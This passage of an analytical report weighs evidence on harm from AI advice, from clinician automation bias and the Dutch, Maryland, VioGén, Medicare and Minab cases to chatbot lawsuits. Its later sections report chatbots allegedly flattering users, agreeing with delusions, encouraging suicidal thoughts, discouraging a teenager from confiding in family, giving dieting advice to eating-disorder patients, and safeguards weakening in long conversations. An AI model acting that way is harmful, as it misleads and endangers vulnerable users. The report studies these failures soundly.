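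Training alone does not seem to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Errors planted in a language model's advice still made their reasoning less accurate. Changing the advice itself has had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained serious errors in three of them. About half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model usually was and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is also AI advice, so its errors would need checking too, particularly any that the three rating models share with ChatGPT.

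Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians override the software. A very low rate could mean that nobody is really checking, but a high rate doesn't prove good judgment, as the red alerts in Nairobi show. A hospital would learn more by separately recording how often staff reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, as Chanda and colleagues did. It would also have to test staff at normal working speed on cases where the software wrongly gives no alert, and repeat the tests after months of use in case their skills have declined. Until the hospital has these measurements, a safety case can include clinician review of the output, but there is no basis for assuming that the review will catch any particular share of errors.

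## Inquiries into risk scores, police alerts and military targeting

Police forces, tax offices, health insurers and armies also use software to advise their staff. They rarely run trials like the one in Nairobi, so most of what the public knows about harm from this software comes from official inquiries, outside audits and news reports. The table ranks five cases by the strength of the evidence, from two completed parliamentary inquiries to press accounts of a military inquiry that remains secret.

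| Case | What the software advised | Who could override it | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Which parents to suspect of fraud | Tax officials | Two parliamentary inquiries |
| 2. School gun alert, Maryland | That a student might have a gun | School safety staff and police | An official timeline and a state inspector general's report |
| 3. VioGén, Spain | How likely a woman's abuser was to attack her again | Police officers | Government figures, an outside audit and press investigations |
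| 4. WISeR, United States | Whether Medicare should pay for a treatment | Licensed clinicians | Hospital data and released government records |
| 5. School strike in Minab, Iran | Which sites to consider as targets | Military officers | A UN inquiry into the strike, but only press reports on the software |

The Dutch inquiries are the most thorough and explain how a government came to ruin thousands of families, but the much smaller Maryland case shows more clearly what happened to a single piece of advice from the software.

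### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

For several years, the Dutch tax authority based its policy against childcare benefit fraud on a risk-detection algorithm. The policy wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). The authority considered dual nationality a risk factor, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024).

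*Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) describes what happened to one couple after the tax office ruled that the mother, Gerda, had committed fraud. The office stopped all her benefits and demanded repayments of 1,500 euros a month, which was more than she earned. When the couple fell behind, the penalties grew from 30,000 to 170,000 euros, and the authorities took their two daughters, both under 11, into care.

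Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. It is unclear how many would have stayed at home without the accusations, because some families may have had other serious problems, but debts like Gerda's could easily have contributed. By early 2024, 722 families had asked the government for help, and the children were back home in only 23 cases.

A 2020 parliamentary report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, described what had happened to the parents. A second committee then examined how it could have happened, as the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* explains. Its explanation, in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and Law"), is mainly about politicians, officials and judges, and hardly about software. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians pressed for tougher enforcement and passed laws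 that left officials little room for leniency. Officials treated warning signs as grounds for suspicion, and judges upheld the harsh results.

In principle, officials and judges could therefore have stopped a false accusation, but the system they worked in discouraged it. A second human check adds little protection if it misses the same errors as the first.

How much of the harm to attribute to the algorithm is still uncertain. The estimate of 26,000 covers everyone wrongly treated as a fraud under the policy and doesn't separate those the algorithm selected from those who came under suspicion in other ways. The algorithm influenced whom the authority investigated, while the law and the authority's officials determined the consequences of an accusation. If the authority had picked parents at random and treated them just as harshly, it might have ruined as many families, though a smaller share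 of those harmed would have been dual nationals.

### A gun alert at a Maryland school

In October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. When he finished, he put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers pulled up minutes later, pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag.

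The school district uses Omnilert, an AI system that looks for weapons. The company said the image closely resembled a firearm and had been verified and forwarded for assessment, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. The rest of the sequence of events comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
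|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Issued the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a school safety specialist from the county police | Reviewed the alert and canceled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| Between 7:17 and 7:23 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
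| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, which under the district's procedure should have ended the matter. But other administrators, including the principal, also receive the alerts and cancellations for information only. The principal had not seen the cancellation and acted on the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had rejected it. By the time the alert reached patrol officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon. The officers would not have known from that description that the report came from software or that three people had already dismissed it.

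Most of the experiments on clinicians tested whether a person can recognize wrong advice. At Kenwood, the reviewers recognized that the alert was wrong, but armed police still came. A developer who counted only the reviewers' decisions would record this alert as a success for human oversight.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reviewed the case the following month. The report found no sign of bias and called for more training, according to The Baltimore Banner. It also found that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert, so headlines such as *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* were wrong about the cause, although police found only the bag.

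Omnilert said its system had worked as designed despite the false alarm, and the police said their response was appropriate for the information they had. Both statements may be true, but neither covers how people passed the alert on, which was the main failure. The alert still contributed, since the principal would have had nothing to report without it.

The encounter upset Allen and his family, but the public record doesn't establish that their distress lasted, as it must to count as psychological harm. It was also a near miss, because police might have shot a frightened teenager if he had reached for his pocket.

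### VioGén and domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, police officers ask her questions and enter the answers into a program called VioGén. It rates her risk of further abuse on a scale from none to extreme, and the rating helps determine what protection she gets. Officers could override the rating, but a 2024 New York Times investigation found that they almost always accepted it (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The New York Times, 2025).

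Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, according to the newspaper's investigation, republished in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A review of 98 of the killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to the AI Incident Database's *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores*. One of them was Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her after the system rated her risk as low. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a 2018 case that was also rated low. Seven months later, the father killed his two daughters.

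It sounds damning that 56 percent of the murdered women had low ratings, but most women in the system have low ratings. In 2024, 83 percent of the 92,000 active cases were in the groups facing little risk. If the 98 killings came from a caseload with the same mix, the death rate among women with higher ratings, relative to the rate among women with low ones, was

$$\frac{43/98}{0.17} \div \frac{55/98}{0.83} \approx 3.8$$

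The ratings therefore seem to contain information about danger. They may contain more than this figure suggests, because women with higher ratings also got more protection, which presumably saved some of them. The calculation is rough, since the killings and the caseload figures cover different periods. But even if women with low ratings are much safer on average, they are so numerous that most of the deaths can still occur in their group, which gets the least protection.

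Killings are also a small part of the harm. Spain's Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén, reported that about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk had reported being harmed again. If those rates applied to 83 percent of the 2024 caseload, between 6,000 and 11,000 women would have reported being harmed again. The number harmed again could be higher, because some women don't go back to the police.

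Outsiders have had little chance to examine how VioGén produces its ratings. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the Spanish auditing group Eticas offered a free, confidential internal audit in 2018, but the ministry did not approve it. In 2021, Eticas and a foundation that supports women survivors of domestic violence began an "adversarial audit", meaning one without the owner's cooperation (Eticas, 2024). The auditors interviewed survivors and used public information, including judicial data on women who had been killed. They counted 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had previously reported abuse to the police. Those who were in VioGén had ratings of "negligible" or "medium".

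The audit's criticisms of the method may be more useful than that count. According to elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022), the audit found that the questions were rigid and allowed no explanation, that the system underestimated psychological violence, and that about 45 percent of cases got the lowest rating. It also criticized the ratings for taking available police resources into account. If so, a low rating could partly reflect a shortage of police staff, and an officer who read it as an estimate of danger would be misled.

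But an audit that starts with cases of murdered women can't measure how often the system is wrong. That would require knowing how many other women gave similar answers, got the same ratings and came to no harm. The auditors did not have the ministry's records of those women.

None of these figures compares VioGén with what police officers would have decided on their own. Officers might well do worse, since few have training in gender-based violence. AlgorithmWatch writes that almost nobody believes things would be better without the system, and The New York Times found that it had reduced repeat attacks overall. But believing that the system is better than nothing doesn't show how many of the 55 women with low ratings an officer would have recognized as being in danger.

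Officers could record their own rating before seeing the program's, and researchers could then check which better predicted later violence. The researchers would have to account for protection, because a woman rated at high risk and then well guarded may come to no harm, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. They could also use these records to see whether officers accept nearly every rating because they agree with it or because they have stopped forming their own view.

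In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system. All of these figures predate the announcement, so they may not describe the version the police use now.

### Treatment approvals in Medicare

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a six-year experiment with AI on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Since January 1, 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to request approval for certain treatments that traditional Medicare used to cover without it. Private contractors review the requests with the help of AI, so the AI is both being tested and serving in an advisory role.

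The main reported harm is delay. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that decisions on standard requests were taking 15 to 20 days after WISeR began, up from three. The University of Washington's medical system alone had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal steroid injections for pain, and the delay could leave them in pain for about two more weeks. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes an Oklahoma farmer who was considering traveling to Kansas for treatment to avoid the approval process.

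Much of the evidence comes from an April report by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, which used hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. Cantwell opposes the pilot and the hospitals have to do the extra paperwork, so both had reasons to stress the problems. An analysis by a Washington Post research service also found delays and strain across the six states, according to RISE's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays*. The digital rights group EFF sued for government records and published about 1,000 pages of contracts, internal status reports and complaints from providers. According to EFF, they show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. The records show that officials had received complaints, though the complaints alone don't prove that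 the problems occurred.

The government presents WISeR as a way to reduce fraud and unnecessary treatment, and to test whether AI can speed up approvals. In response to fears of automated denials, it says a licensed clinician must decide every denial. Before the launch, Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026* reported that the program also exempts emergencies and services whose delay could put patients in substantial danger.

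These safeguards don't address the main complaint, which is delay. Having a clinician review each denial may prevent wrongful refusals, but a long wait harms patients in pain even if every decision is correct. The exemption protects patients whom a delay would endanger, but a bad back rarely qualifies. The contractors' pay is also tied to savings, which gives them a reason to be slow to approve treatment, whatever their software recommends.

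Cantwell told Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at a Senate hearing that the delays suggested "AI is being used as a denial device". The evidence doesn't establish that, because the hospitals compared a system with no advance approval to one that has both advance approval and AI. The delays may come mainly from the new paperwork. To isolate the effect of AI, Medicare would have to compare contractors who use it with contractors who review the same kinds of request without it. Dates for each stage of a request would also show whether it had waited for the software, a clinician or missing documents.

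KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that a House committee voted in September 2025 to block funding for Medicare's WISeR pilot, but that the final spending law omitted the ban. Members of the House have also written to Medicare's administrator to demand more data, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

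### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

The strongest public findings come from a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts, which reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the experts concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds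 to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the US had intelligence that a senior commander was there but did not adequately verify it, and acted recklessly. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. That is compatible with the mission's finding if the officers meant to hit the building but did not know it was a school.

The mission interviewed 73 people for its wider report on Iran and examined satellite images, photographs and video. The US did not answer its requests for information and meetings. Its reported findings on Minab concern how US forces verified the target, not what any software recommended.

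The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). O'Connor writes that it helped the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These accounts are good evidence that Maven was in use on the day of the strike, but not of what it contributed to the strike.

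The public depends on leaks to learn what military targeting systems recommend. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was an opinion rather than a firsthand account. Nobody has published the recommendation, the information that came with it or a record of how long anyone spent checking it.

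Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

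#### Old intelligence or too much trust in AI

The press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images from years before the strike showed walls between the two, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed this but nobody updated the main targeting database. Bloomberg's sources also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

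The reports disagree about why the correction never reached the people who chose the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 but the military's systems were not connected and the note went unseen. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

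Both could be true, since one concerns a note about a single building and the other concerns general warnings about old data. But they call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would help if nobody had seen the note, though it would do little if commanders were already ignoring the warnings on their screens. "Over-reliance on AI" would then also be a poor description, because commanders would have trusted the software's targets while disregarding its warnings.

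Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This may be correct in that Maven processed a false record as designed. But it doesn't settle whether Maven contributed, which depends on whether officers would have been more likely to discover the school without it. They might not have been, because a team working by hand from the same database would have started with the same mistake. In 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

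Maven's most plausible contribution is speed. Suppose reviewers miss one civilian site in every 1,000 proposed targets. With the same level of care, they would miss about one every 100 days at ten strikes a day, and about one a day at 1,000 strikes a day. If they also had less time for each target, the error rate would rise. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. Palantir has since begun to emphasize civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

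Other evidence about Maven has limited relevance here. Air Force Times reported Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are two years older than the Minab strike, and press accounts attribute the error there to an old label in a database rather than a misread image. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examines early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but a war can become deadlier for many other reasons.

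#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these questions. Reuters first reported that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly hostile account, cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. They were still secret on November 26.

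### What inquiries, audits and reporters can find out

A parliamentary inquiry can trace a failure across institutions, so it can explain better than a technical audit why nobody corrected the software. The Dutch committee could criticize ministries, judges and parliament itself. But committee members studying decades of policy have little reason to measure how many people a model wrongly flagged. Inquiries are also slow, and although parliament had documented the scandal in 2020, parents had to wait until 2024 for an official explanation.

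Auditors can measure a model's errors if they get the data. Without it, they depend on public records, in which deaths are far easier to find than cases that ended well. The system's owner therefore strongly influences how much an audit can prove, and can later dismiss the audit as incomplete.

Reporters are often the only ones to publish what a government withholds, as in Minab. Their anonymous sources may know the facts but still have reasons to shift the blame to another agency or a machine. Several reports that draw on the same inquiry also confirm less than they seem to. Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and CNN may have spoken to different officials, but if those officials had all read the same draft report, its mistakes would appear in all three accounts.

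Inquiries and press reports can trace how a piece of advice led to a decision if somebody kept a record, but like accident investigations, they can't show how often harm occurs. The Kenwood timeline has only five entries, but they are enough to place the failure between the canceled alert and the principal's call. A similar log for Minab would have to show when Maven proposed the site, which warnings appeared with it, who approved the strike and how long they had to decide.

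## Clinical and court records on chatbot advice

The clinicians in Nairobi and the reviewers at Kenwood High School were trained to make the decisions that software advised them on. When somebody asks a chatbot about a symptom or a suicidal thought, the person judging the answer is usually the one in trouble, who may be ill, frightened or 14 years old. Chatbots leave a word-for-word record of their advice, which few other advisers do. But normally only the user and the company have it, so outsiders depend on what doctors and lawyers choose to publish.

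A general chatbot can become a medical adviser without anybody deciding that it should, because its developer trains it to answer questions on almost any subject. A user who asks about her medication gets a reply as fluent as one about a recipe. She may act on it without showing it to a doctor, and nobody has tested how people like her fare when they do. When Live Science asked OpenAI about one such case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Those terms may matter in court, but people can still ask the chatbot medical questions and get answers.

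### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

Harmful advice can also come from a chatbot that specialists designed for patients. Researchers built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. The version they studied was rule-based, so it could only choose among responses people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these patients.

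In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature that could write new responses. The researchers' studies provided no evidence of what this feature would write. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be accurate if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms. In that case, nobody reviewed the change because Cass treated it as routine maintenance and NEDA assumed it still had the product the researchers had tested.

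In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her advice on losing weight, including a daily calorie limit. Such advice can reinforce an eating disorder, though it might be ordinary for other people. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. A psychologist who tried the chatbot before NEDA took it down got similar advice, according to Gizmodo.

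In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders group had already complained that Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she could not identify the incident. According to Rauws, Cass dealt with that answer right away, and the snack advice was also removed quickly. However, correcting individual answers does little to prevent a generative system from producing new unsuitable ones.

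Thompson said that NEDA had not seen anything like Maxwell's conversation among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa, according to the AI Incident Database. If NEDA had read every conversation, the rate would be below about one user in 1,760 by the rule of three. But Thompson didn't say that NEDA had read them all, and some of those people may have used Tessa before the upgrade. Maxwell and the psychologist were both testing the chatbot, so their screenshots document a hazard rather than an injury. It is unknown how many patients received such advice or whether it made any of them worse.

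### A case of bromide poisoning

The bromide case does involve an injury. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. Blood tests gave his doctors an important clue. His *anion gap*, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels, was

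$$141 - (126 + 36) = -21$$

The gap is normally positive, so the chloride reading of 126 seemed wrong. Common laboratory instruments can register large amounts of bromide as chloride. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromide poisoning was the most likely cause. A bromide test later measured 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

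In his first 24 hours in the hospital, the man became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. The doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug. His symptoms improved over his three-week stay. He stopped taking the drug before he went home, and he was still well two weeks later.

As the patient recovered, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. After reading in a ChatGPT response that bromide could replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

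The laboratory results are strong evidence that bromide made the patient ill, but the evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is much weaker because it rests on his own account. The doctors had no record of the conversation and wrote that they would never know exactly what he had read. They suspected that ChatGPT had suggested bromide for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

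This test makes the man's story plausible, but it can't reconstruct his conversation, because a chatbot's answers vary and depend on earlier messages. If he never mentioned food, the chatbot failed by not asking what the bromide was for, but if he did, it recommended using a poison in food. These hazards have different remedies, and only the missing conversation could show which one occurred.

Two lawsuits from 2026 also allege physical harm from health advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The full conversations, if they survive, would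 be better evidence than the doctors in the bromide case had.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

A legal complaint gives the plaintiff's version of events. Any chat messages it quotes are better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although the plaintiff's lawyers chose them. The company may dispute the facts, or it may argue only that it isn't legally responsible. In early rulings, judges usually decide whether and where a case can proceed, and they may assume for that purpose that the allegations are true. The table lists five prominent suits, and none of the court steps in it decided whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

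| Plaintiff and main defendant | Filed | Central allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia against Character.AI | October 2024 | Intimate exchanges with chatbots led to her 14-year-old son's suicide | Settlement |
| Matthew and Maria Raine against OpenAI | August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts | Coordination with 11 other suits |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams against OpenAI | December 2025 | ChatGPT fed the delusions of the son who killed her | Coordination with the Raine suit |
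| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | December 2025 | The same delusions led Adams's son to kill himself | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| Joel Gavalas against Google | March 2026 | Google's Gemini drew his 36-year-old son into a delusional world before his suicide | Filed in federal court |

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI let people chat with AI characters, most of which other users had created. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, used it extensively before his death. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

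*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties settled in 2025. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organizations that brought the suit, still listed it as active in February 2026, perhaps because parties can agree on terms well before a court closes a case. A settlement does not establish cause. Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer.

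#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm, summarizes their allegations on a page that also invites new clients. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it gave him instructions and encouragement that contributed to his death.

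In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, that he had been at risk of suicide long before he used it, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, the Raines' account could still be true, because the same conversations could also contain the harmful messages they describe. A court would need to see what ChatGPT wrote at the most dangerous moments and whether the conversation continued after its warnings.

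In February 2026, a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 ChatGPT suits, including the Raines' suit. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused the suits until a coordinating judge took over. The Judicial Council then centralized them in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The courts had found that the suits raised common questions but had not ruled on them.

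#### The Adams and Soelberg suits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Each estate sued OpenAI. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. It also alleges that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. According to the same complaint, he had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol.

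OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because the Adams suit was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. This distinction is also useful outside court, because a chatbot might make a man afraid of his mother without making him suicidal, so evidence for one effect doesn't establish the other.

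#### Other claims and defenses

More suits followed in 2026. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, and the group expected these to join the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

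Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, and Florida had sued in June. Their main claim is that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states may be able to prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory might not settle whether it did.

Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI staff reviewed the shooter's account eight months before the attack and urged managers to alert the police, but the managers refused. According to Edelson PC, which represents the families, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not contact the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized. In a suit over another shooting, at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and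 had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept the argument about duty without deciding whether the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT influenced him.

Judges can also act before establishing the facts. In April 2026, one ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fueled his delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes this as a temporary restraining order, which aims to prevent harm while the case continues and is not a finding that the chatbot caused any.

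### How a conversation could cause harm

In a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California, lawyers for the plaintiffs in the coordinated suits blame ChatGPT's flattery, humanlike expressions of empathy, memory for intimate details, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability.

#### Agreement with false beliefs

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to flatter and agree is called *sycophancy*. When a user describes a false suspicion, the chatbot may tell them it makes sense. The user takes this as confirmation and returns with a stronger version. If the chatbot has access to earlier conversations, it can build on the same story the next day.

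Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why such agreement is misleading:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{agrees})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false})}$$

If a chatbot agrees with 90 percent of suspicions whether or not they are true, its agreement should not change how likely the user thinks a suspicion is. But if the user thinks it would agree with only 30 percent of false suspicions, he will believe it is three times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, so each agreement will triple the odds he assigns. If he also treats each agreement as independent, four of them would raise a suspicion he considered 1 percent likely to about 45 percent. People with psychosis don't calculate like this, but the example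 shows how even a fairly reasonable person could go wrong by treating a chatbot that agrees with most suspicions as an independent judge.

Chat records can directly show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion. The messages that Soelberg's estate describes would be evidence of such agreement if the full record confirms them. Whether the agreement strengthened his belief has to be inferred. If his claims became more extreme each time the chatbot agreed, that would support the inference, but an untreated illness could produce the same pattern.

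#### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Early on, a statement about suicide stands out, and the model may refer the user to a crisis line, as its developers trained it to do. After hundreds of messages, the same statement is a small part of a long exchange in which the model has already adopted a tone or role. The pattern of the conversation may then influence the reply more than the training does. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

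That acknowledgment supports the mechanism in general but doesn't show that it operated in any particular death. The Raine and Adams complaints refer to months of conversations, which could mean a few very long ones or many short ones. To test whether the safeguards weakened, an expert would compare the chatbot's replies to similar statements early and late in the same conversation. The expert would also need to check whether OpenAI had changed the model in between and whether the user had learned phrasing that avoided the safeguards.

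#### Displacement of human help

A chatbot is available at any hour and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely. A person in distress may therefore confide in it first and then stop confiding in anybody else. Relatives who might have noticed the danger don't hear about it, and the chatbot can't sit with the person or drive them to a hospital. The Raines allege that ChatGPT actively discouraged Adam from talking to his family.

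Even if a chat record shows that the chatbot wrote such a message, it can't show whether the user would otherwise have told somebody. Some people confide in a chatbot because they already have nobody to talk to, so it may displace very little contact with other people. Investigators would have to find out from other sources whether the person used to talk to friends, relatives or a therapist and stopped.

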